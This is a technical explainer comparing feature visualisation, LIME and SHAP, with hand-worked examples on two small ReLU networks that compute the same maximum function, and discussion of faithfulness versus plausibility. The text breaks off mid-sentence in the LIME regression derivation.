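# Feature visualisation, LIME and SHAP compared: what each explanation method reads from a neural network's hidden layers

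## What an explanation method can read from a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the settings of that arithmetic. A large network has millions or billions of settings, and no one could tell from a list of them why the network labelled one photograph a husky and the next a wolf. Explanation methods try to provide part of the answer. Feature visualisation constructs an input, usually an image, that strongly activates one chosen component inside a network. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) score each piece of an input, such as a word in an email or a patch of a photograph, by how much it contributed to a single prediction.

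LIME and Kernel SHAP, the general form of SHAP, need only the network's outputs for a series of altered inputs. Feature visualisation needs access to components of the hidden layers. Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, works backwards through the hidden layers but returns scores only for the input. Whether looking inside the network makes an explanation more trustworthy depends largely on how the method uses what it finds there.

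### Units, layers, weights and gradients

A unit is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The output is the unit's activation for that input. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −1 and no constant. On the input (3, 4) its total is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so its activation is 2. On the input (1, 4) its total is −2, so its activation is 0.

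Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. In networks for images, many units share one set of weights and apply it at different positions in the picture. Researchers often treat such a group, called a channel, as a single unit because there are too many individual units to inspect. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts over 5,000 channels in nine layers of Inception V1, an image classifier. Most language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers as alternating between blocks of units, which also apply the same weights at every position in the text, and attention modules, which carry information from one position to another. A hidden unit in a language model therefore has a separate activation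 for each position.

Weights stay the same from one input to the next once training is over. Activations change with every input.

A gradient measures how fast one number changes as another increases slightly. Training uses gradients of the network's error with respect to its weights to work out which way to adjust them. Explanation methods usually keep the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to the input, such as how much the score for "husky" would rise if one pixel became slightly brighter. They can also take the gradient of a value inside the network, such as a unit's activation. For the unit with weights 2 and −1, the gradient of its activation at (3, 4) is 2 for the first input and −1 for the second. At (1, 4) both are 0, because the total stays below zero after a small change in either input and the ReLU still outputs 0. For a deep network, software computes gradients with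 the chain rule, multiplying rates of change layer by layer from the chosen value back to the input.

### Outputs, activations, gradients and weights

An explanation method may have access to four kinds of information: the network's outputs for inputs the user chooses, the activations of hidden units, the gradients, and the weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the units connect can calculate the other three.

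*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies outside scrutiny of AI systems in a similar way. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also use the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access ranges between the two, with the developer disclosing some internal information, such as certain activations. A developer can also let outsiders run white-box procedures on its own servers without letting them copy the weights. None of the methods compared here alters the network, so fine-tuning isn't relevant to them. The relevant distinction is between black-box methods, which use outputs alone, and white-box methods, which use activations, gradients or weights.

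The gradient of a network's output measures how the output responds to the input, so it can be estimated without access to the network's internals, by changing inputs slightly and comparing outputs. Some black-box attacks on AI systems do this, and Casper and colleagues regard them as inefficient substitutes for a calculation that is trivial with white-box access. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes the same point mathematically. The chain rule passes through the intermediate steps of a calculation, but the result does not depend on what those steps were. The gradient of a hidden unit's activation is different, because it concerns a component that the outputs do not expose separately.

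A method can use a network's internals to compute an explanation without reporting anything about them. The clearest example is Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) designed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to use a network's layered structure for speed. It combines scores for small components into scores for the whole network, but its final scores cover only the input and don't show which hidden units took part. Barez and colleagues place SHAP and LIME among methods that identify which inputs matter but leave out the computation that links inputs to outputs. They add that researchers can apply the same scoring methods to a hidden layer, where the work begins to overlap with the study of mechanisms. Feature visualisation, by contrast, produces an input image that gives evidence about a hidden unit.

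### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" causes confusion because it means one thing in LIME and SHAP and another in feature visualisation.

An input feature is a part of the input that receives a score, and it can differ from the form in which the network receives the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, separates the two. A text classifier may work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers standing for words, while the explanation scores the presence or absence of each word. An image classifier receives three colour values per pixel, while the explanation scores patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The person who sets up the explanation chooses these features, and the choice limits what the explanation can show. The paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present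 or absent patches cannot show that the model relied on the tone of the whole picture.

A learned feature is a pattern, such as sepia tone, that something in a hidden layer responds to and that nobody picked in advance. In image classifiers, early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, and late layers to objects and their parts. A single unit can respond to several unrelated patterns. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows one that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. Findings like this have led researchers to study directions as well as single units. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and its strength on a given input is the same weighted combination of their activations. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant, meaning that turning it up or down should change the model's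 behaviour in the way we would expect from the supposed pattern. A picture of what excites a unit does not by itself show that this requirement is met.

Scoring input features is called attribution. The older literature is inconsistent about the name, and Olah and colleagues note that some writers had called attribution "feature visualization".

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation describes one prediction, and a global one describes the model's behaviour across inputs. LIME and SHAP scores are local. A word that pushed one email towards "spam" may matter little in most others, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation that matches the model well near one input does not necessarily match it well overall. Feature visualisation is global in the sense that it doesn't start from a particular input, though it covers only one small part of the network at a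 time.

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a model after training, whereas some models are designed to be understandable from the start. LIME and Kernel SHAP are also model-agnostic. They treat the model as a black box, so they work equally well on a neural network or a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees with no hidden units. Deep SHAP and feature visualisation need a neural network.

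The most important distinction is between faithful explanations and plausible ones. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it encourages unjustified reliance.

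Helping people do a task better does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human ratings of explanations from any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was right would already understand the model.

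Faithfulness can only be tested indirectly, and the tests do not all measure the same thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. Part of the problem is that researchers define faithfulness differently. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to how the model behaves near an input, while Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process. These definitions are equivalent only if a model's behaviour determines its reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption in much of the literature: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption,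 a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. They state the assumption without arguing for it. Barez and colleagues reject it, holding that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

### Two networks with the same outputs

The disagreement is easier to examine on networks small enough to work through by hand. Networks A and B each take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and have one hidden layer of two ReLU units. Each network outputs the sum of its two units' activations.

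- Network A has the hidden units a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂).
- Network B has the hidden units b₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and b₂ = ReLU(x₁).

In A, a₂ equals x₂ because x₂ is never negative. If x₁ is larger than x₂, a₁ is x₁ − x₂, and the sum is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. Otherwise, a₁ is 0 and the sum is x₂. The output is therefore max(x₁, x₂). The same argument holds for B with the inputs swapped, since b₂ is x₁ and b₁ adds any amount by which x₂ exceeds x₁. Both use the identity max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), which appears in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) uses pairwise maxima of this sort to build the maximum of longer lists.

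| Input (x₁, x₂) | a₁ | a₂ | Output of A | b₁ | b₂ | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Network A starts from x₂ and tops it up when x₁ is larger, while network B starts from x₁ and tops it up when x₂ is larger. The weights show the difference, and so do the activations wherever the inputs are unequal. The outputs never do. Nor do the gradients of the output: at (0.9, 0.4) the output of either network rises one for one with x₁ and does not respond to x₂. In A this is the net result of two units, because a small rise in x₂ lowers a₁ by exactly as much as it raises a₂. In B the unit b₁ is off and b₂ ignores x₂ altogether. (Where x₁ equals x₂ the output has a kink, and neither network has a gradient there.)

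Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. A and B meet this definition only if inputs are restricted to numbers between 0 and 1. On the input (0.5, −0.5), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.5, so anyone who could test inputs outside that range could tell the networks apart from their outputs alone.

Whether an explanation should distinguish them inside the range is disputed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the difference an accident, since training can settle on either set of weights for reasons as slight as its random starting point, and they think it undesirable for attributions to vary for such reasons. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) takes the same position, noting that two networks can represent exactly the same function and differ greatly in their first layer. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the requirement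 for a newer attribution method. These works all concern attribution, which aims to explain the output. For someone who wants to know how the network arrives at the output, a₁ and b₁ are what needs explaining.

### Four methods compared

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, searches for an input that maximises a unit's activation. LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network near one input. The two forms of SHAP approximate Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total among contributors. Both need a baseline, a value or dataset that stands in for an input feature treated as absent.

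| Method | What it receives | What it reads | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | A trained network, a chosen unit, channel or direction, and a starting image, often random noise | The target's activation and its gradient with respect to the input | An input that strongly activates the target |
| LIME | Any model, one input divided into input features, and a measure of closeness to that input | Outputs for altered copies of the input | Weights for a small number of input features |
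| Kernel SHAP | Any model, one input divided into input features, and a baseline | Outputs for copies with some input features replaced by the baseline | One score per input feature |
| Deep SHAP | A neural network, one input and a baseline | Weights and activations, working back layer by layer from the output | One score per input feature |

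## How feature visualisation uses a hidden unit

During training, a network's weights change while its training examples stay the same. Feature visualisation does the opposite. It keeps the weights fixed and changes the input until one chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Written as a formula, the method looks for

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, R(x) is a penalty for inputs that look unnatural in some specified way, and "arg max" means the input at which the quantity in brackets is largest.

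### The ascent loop

There are far too many possible images to try them all, so the method climbs towards a peak in small steps, a procedure called gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image, usually random noise.
2. Run the network forwards as far as the chosen unit and record its activation.
3. Work backwards from the unit to the image to find the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel.
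4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation and lowers the penalty: new x = x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small step sizes.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

The loop finds a local peak, which may not be the highest one. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method for hidden units in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, under the name activation maximisation. They rescaled the image after every step, instead of using a penalty, so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) stayed at the average for the dataset. Without such a limit, multiplying every pixel value by ten could raise the activation without changing the pattern.

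Erhan and colleagues trained their networks on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12-pixel patches of photographs. For each unit they ran the search from nine random images, and most runs ended at roughly the same picture. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. The runs no longer converged on one picture when the patches were 20 × 20 pixels. They suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images only because those images were so simple.

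### A worked example: networks A and B

The loop can be followed by hand on networks A and B, which are small. The first hidden unit of A is a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the starting point (0.6, 0.4), its activation is 0.2 and its gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, four steps lead to (1, 0), where a₁ reaches its maximum of 1. The first hidden unit of B is b₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and ascent from (0.4, 0.6) ends at (0, 1). The two networks have identical outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, including both of these endpoints, so the difference between the pictures comes entirely from the hidden layer.

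Whether the ascent works depends on where it starts. At (0.2, 0.7) the ReLU of a₁ is off, so its gradient is zero and the ascent never moves. The same happens wherever x₁ is smaller than x₂, which is half of all possible starts. Erhan and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem in their networks by maximising the unit's total before it passes through the fixed function. For a₁ that total is x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is the same everywhere, and ascent from (0.2, 0.7) then reaches (1, 0) in eight steps. This only helps with the chosen unit's own ReLU. Units that are off in lower layers still block part of the gradient, because a gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the ReLU is on (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*).

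The second unit of A, a₂ = ReLU(x₂), has its highest activation wherever x₂ is 1, whatever the value of x₁. Ascent from (0.6, 0.4) ends at (0.6, 1), and ascent from (0.1, 0.4) ends at (0.1, 1). The value of x₁ in each result comes from the starting point, so it is not evidence about the unit. Similarly, b₂ = ReLU(x₁) has its highest activation wherever x₁ is 1.

A penalty removes the ambiguity but can hide differences between units. If R(x) is 0.1 × (x₁² + x₂²), the only best input for a₂ is (0, 1), but x₁ is 0 only because of the penalty. The picture is now the same as the one for b₁, although b₁ falls as x₁ rises and a₂ ignores x₁. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so a fair comparison of the two networks has to use the whole set of pictures from each. With the penalty, both networks produce the same set, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without it, repeated random starts distinguish them.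 Network A has one unit that peaks at (1, 0) and one that peaks all along the edge x₂ = 1, while B has one that peaks at (0, 1) and one that peaks all along the edge x₁ = 1.

### Why plain ascent produces noise

A vast number of different photographs can give a unit the same activation. CaffeNet, an image classifier common in this research, takes colour images of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Tiny changes to that many numbers can add up to a large change in activation without forming any visible shape. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows the result of plain ascent on CaffeNet's output for "bell pepper". The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Similarly, ascent from a real photograph of a school bus can change the image almost imperceptibly and lead a network to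 label it "ostrich".

The causes of the fine-scale noise in these images are only partly understood. Olah and colleagues point to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that photographs consist mainly of gradual changes across the image, whereas the gradient often has large components at the finest scale. Gradient ascent therefore fills the image with fine detail that photographs rarely contain.

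Much of the work on the method since 2009 has gone into finding better constraints. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image and used a penalty proportional to the sum of squared pixel values, similar to the one in the worked example. They maximised class scores, which are outputs rather than hidden units, and the resulting images show recognisable fragments of an object, often repeated. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints and produced clearer images for units in every layer. *Feature Visualization* (2017) sorted the available techniques into three families.

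Frequency penalties directly reduce high-frequency noise. One common method penalises the total difference between neighbouring pixels, and another blurs the image slightly at every step. Both also suppress real edges because these, like noise, are sharp changes between pixels.

Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so a pattern survives only if the unit still responds to it after these changes. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions tends to disappear. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

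Learned priors restrict the search to images that resemble real ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, a second network, the generator, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. Gradient ascent changes the code instead of the pixels, and the gradient passes back through the target network and then through the generator. The results look the most like photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the target network and which from the generator.

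Olah and colleagues also changed how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to stripes a pixel wide. In a Fourier parameterisation, the program stores the size and position of each wave, takes gradients with respect to those numbers, and converts them to pixels before each run of the network. Rescaling the waves slows the growth of fine stripes relative to broad shapes. The peaks stay where they were, but the ascent may reach a different one. Olah and colleagues couldn't establish whether this only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. A later method, MACO, does add a constraint. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, it holds the size of each wave at its value in natural images and adjusts only the positions. Fel (2024) used MACO in *Sparks of Explainability* to picture concepts extracted from a network.

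All these choices involve a trade-off. With weak constraints, the picture depends mainly on the unit but may look unlike any input the network receives. Strong constraints produce realistic pictures, but the realism may not come from the unit. Settings that work on everyday photographs may also fail in other fields. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, tried the method on medical imaging networks and concluded that simple activation maximisation was not enough to give visual insight into those networks.

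### Choosing a target

The same loop works for any quantity with a gradient.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | Its activation, at one position in an image network | Yes |
| Channel | Its activations at all positions together | Yes |
| Direction | A weighted combination of a layer's activations | Yes |
| Whole layer | The sum of its squared activations, as in the DeepDream images | Yes |
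| Class score | The network's raw score for one class | No |
| Class probability | The score after conversion to a probability | No |

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use channels. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the idea to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, by treating one hidden unit across all patches as a channel. A direction can combine units. Olah and colleagues added a unit for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" and got a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also often produced interpretable pictures, though less often than single units did.

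Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's raw score rather than its probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. With two classes whose scores are both 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first score to 4 lifts the first class's probability to about 0.88, but so does lowering the second score to 0. Maximising a probability can therefore yield an image that merely lacks signs of the other classes.

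Visualising an output does not show what a hidden unit responds to, even though the output's gradient passes through all the hidden layers. For example, networks A and B both output the larger of x₁ and x₂, which is highest wherever either input is 1. Maximising the output therefore gives the same set of inputs for both, and no choice of starting points or penalty will distinguish the networks.

### What the method uses and what it ignores

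When the target is a hidden unit, the optimisation loop uses the unit's activation and, through the gradient, the weights on every path from the input to that unit.

Feature visualisation doesn't use the layers above the unit, so deleting them would leave the picture unchanged. Suppose network A's output were a₂ − a₁ instead of a₁ + a₂. The picture for a₁ would still be (1, 0), although a rise in a₁ would now lower the output. Finding out what a unit does once it is active requires another method. In 2018, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that the earlier work had missed something important, the connection between units and the network's behaviour.

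The objective also leaves out the other units in the same layer. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made for a classifier's "hartebeest" output is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The "impala" activation can even be the higher of the two. The picture may then show only features that the two classes share. A modified objective can correct for this by rewarding the target's activation only to the extent that it exceeds the others in the layer. Erhan and colleagues checked for overlap by feeding each unit's picture to the other units, and found that most pictures were fairly specific to their own unit.

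The result also leaves out how the unit responds to inputs far from its peak. A unit that computes ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂ − 9) peaks at (1, 0) with an activation of 1, as a₁ does. At (0.9, 0.4), however, a₁ has an activation of 0.5 and the new unit has an activation of 0. The new unit activates only when x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.9, so the two units behave quite differently on most inputs. This matters because ordinary inputs rarely come close to the peak. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observed a large gap between the activations that visualisations and natural images produce. They also found that the two kinds of image take largely different paths through a network, and proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small class of functions.

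### Evolving images for real neurons

Gradients make the search efficient, but they aren't essential. Neuroscientists face the same question about brain cells, and they can record how fast a neuron fires but have no weights from which to compute a gradient. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) combined an image generator with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. They showed 40 generated images to a macaque while recording from its inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. For the next generation, the algorithm kept the codes of the ten images that produced the most firing unchanged, and mixed and mutated existing codes to make 30 new ones. An experiment ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

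The firing rate in response to the generated images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved images produced the higher response in 24 of them.

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the procedure on artificial networks, where they could compare it with an exhaustive search of real photographs. The procedure could try 10,000 images per unit and received only the unit's activation for each one. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the evolved image produced an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million photographs. Evolved images also produced higher activations than the best photograph for typical units in CaffeNet's hidden layers.

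Feature visualisation therefore requires less access to the network than its usual form uses. If a developer kept every weight secret but let outsiders submit images and read one hidden unit's activation, the outsiders could still visualise that unit. They would need many more runs of the network than with gradients, because a single gradient gives the effect of every pixel at once. They could not do it without the activation, which neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP reads.

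Work on biological neurons also gives the clearest measurement of how much an image generator contributes. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once for the same recording site, one using a generator of abstract textures and the other a generator of realistic objects. At one site, the texture search produced a brown curved surface and the object search produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the site fired about equally to both. Someone who saw only the second image would probably conclude that the site responds to birds. The choice of generator can also determine whether a search succeeds. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of visual processing, the texture generator succeeded in all ten experiments and the object generator in none.

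### Units with several meanings, and the use of real images

When a unit responds to several unrelated patterns, its activation has several peaks, and a single run of gradient ascent finds one of them. A standard example is the unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars. To show the other patterns, Olah and colleagues generate several images together and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. The varied images can also correct a misleading first impression. One unit's image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes, but the varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. However, the added term can introduce irrelevant details, and the method does not determine how different the images should be.

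Visual neurons show the same behaviour. Wang and Ponce describe how a single neuron might respond strongly to photographs of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They considered whether such a neuron stands for several unrelated things or for one small detail that the pictures share. The two images evolved for a site tended to match in small regions more than images from different sites did. This favours a shared detail, but the tendency was weak and they did not rule out the alternative. A collection of pictures cannot answer the same question about a unit in a network.

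A simpler way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large collection of real images through the network and display the ones with the highest activations, commonly the top nine. This requires the unit's activation but no gradient, and because the images are real, it needs no penalty or generator to make them look natural. A researcher can also look at images that activate the unit moderately or not at all, which ascent towards a peak does not provide. For the fur unit, the real images confirmed the revised reading and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

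Real images also have weaknesses. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. If a unit responds to several patterns, the top nine images may all show the same one, and the collection may not contain the pattern that activates the unit most. Erhan and colleagues raised the first of these problems in 2009, along with the difficulty of deciding how many images to keep and working out what they have in common. An optimised image can help to separate the bird from the branch, because nothing in the ascent favours drawing a branch that doesn't raise the activation. Olah and colleagues therefore use both, forming a hypothesis from the optimised images and checking it against real ones.

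## How LIME and Kernel SHAP explain from outputs alone

Unlike feature visualisation, LIME and Kernel SHAP work from outputs alone. Dieber and Kirrane (2020) note in *Why model why?* that LIME does so even when a model's inner workings can be inspected.

### The LIME algorithm

Suppose a spam filter gives an email a 90% probability of being spam, and someone wants to know which words were responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed these steps:

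1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching off parts at random. For each copy, pick the number of parts to keep first, and then pick which ones.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of a small number of parts.

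The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.3 for "winner" means the word's presence raises the surrogate's estimated spam probability by 0.3. Switching off a word means deleting it, and switching off an image patch means turning it grey. For tables, the default version of LIME divides each numerical column into four ranges and counts a part as present if the copy's value falls in the same range as the original.

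Written as a formula, LIME looks for the surrogate

ξ(x) = arg min [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)], with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the model, g is a candidate surrogate and "arg min" means the g for which the quantity in brackets is smallest. Each copy has two forms: z is the version that the model receives, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts are present. L adds up the squared differences between the model and the surrogate, multiplied by the closeness weights πₓ(z). The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long. LIME therefore selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

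The closeness weights come from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, the distance depends only on how many words are missing, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out. Deleting "not" therefore moves a copy exactly as far from the original as deleting "the". The released code uses 2σ² instead of σ². At its default kernel width for text, a copy missing half the original's words has a weight of about 0.5.

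Running the model takes most of the computing time. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around ten minutes. They also warned that a linear surrogate may fit badly if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. Users can check the fit by measuring how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on the altered copies.

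### An example: the newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier with no hidden layers, to separate posts in a Christian discussion group from posts in an atheist one. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction was a short bar chart of words with positive and negative weights, including "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words come from post headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheist group.

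The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset. The held-out posts contained the same pattern, so the problem did not show in the accuracy figure. On a separate collection of web pages about Christianity and atheism, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

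LIME supplied the list of words, but a person had to recognise that "Posting" was irrelevant. The case also suited LIME well because the classifier's inputs were single words, the same parts that LIME scored, so no information was lost in converting one to the other.

### Shapley values

LIME's closeness weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived weights with a firmer justification, using the game theory rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

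Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution depends on who else is there, so no single comparison settles it. Shapley's rule considers every order in which the employees could arrive, notes how much the profit rises when a given employee comes in, and takes the average. In an explanation, the parts of the input replace the employees and the model's output replaces the profit:

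φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of parts that does not contain part i. M is the total number of parts, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of all M! orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

Lundberg and Lee list three properties that these scores have:

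- Local accuracy: the scores add up to the model's output for the input, minus its output with every part absent.
- Missingness: a part that is already absent from the original input has a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every combination of other parts, the part's score does not fall.

They then used earlier results in game theory to show that Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties, among explanations that consist of a constant plus one score for each part present. Any other method of this form, including LIME with its usual weights, therefore violates at least one property. The theorem assumes v is already defined, so it does not determine what the model's output "with a part absent" should mean.

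Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with people's intuitions. They asked 52 people to divide the winnings of three men in a story, who together earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men answered five, four and no questions correctly, so they earned $5. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the results of the other methods tested. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence that the scores are plausible, not that they are faithful.

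### Kernel SHAP

The number of combinations doubles with every additional part. Ten parts require 1,024 runs of the model, and 30 parts require more than a billion. Kernel SHAP makes the calculation practical by turning it into a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it has no sparsity penalty, covers every combination, and gives a copy with k of its M parts present the weight

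π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M. This forces the surrogate to match the model exactly when all parts are absent and when all are present, which guarantees local accuracy.

Unlike LIME's weights, these are largest for copies with nearly all or nearly none of the parts present. With ten parts, the weight is 1/10 for a copy with nine parts or one part present, and 1/700 for a copy with five. LIME gives a nearly empty copy the least weight because it is far from the original. For a Shapley value, a nearly empty copy is as informative as a nearly complete one, since it shows what a part does almost on its own.

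When an input has more than a few parts, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a random sample of combinations, so its scores are estimates. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, proved again that the full regression is equivalent to Shapley's formula, and showed that the variance of such estimates falls as the sample grows.

### The scores for networks A and B

Both methods are simple enough to work through on networks A and B, which have different hidden units but both output the larger of x₁ and x₂ when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input to explain is (1, 0.5), and 0 represents an absent value.

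| Parts present | Input to the network | Output of A | Output of B | LIME weight | Kernel SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ only | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | infinite |

The Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two possible orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it raises the output to 0.5, and x₁ adds the other 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, which add up to the output of 1.

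Kernel SHAP reaches the same numbers by regression. The infinite weights fix the surrogate's constant at 0 and make the two scores add up to 1. The outputs with one part present are 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, so the best fit subtracts 0.25 from each, giving scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

The LIME weights in the table follow from the exponential kernel if D² is the number of absent parts and σ² is about 1.44. Without a sparsity penalty, the weighted least-squares fit is

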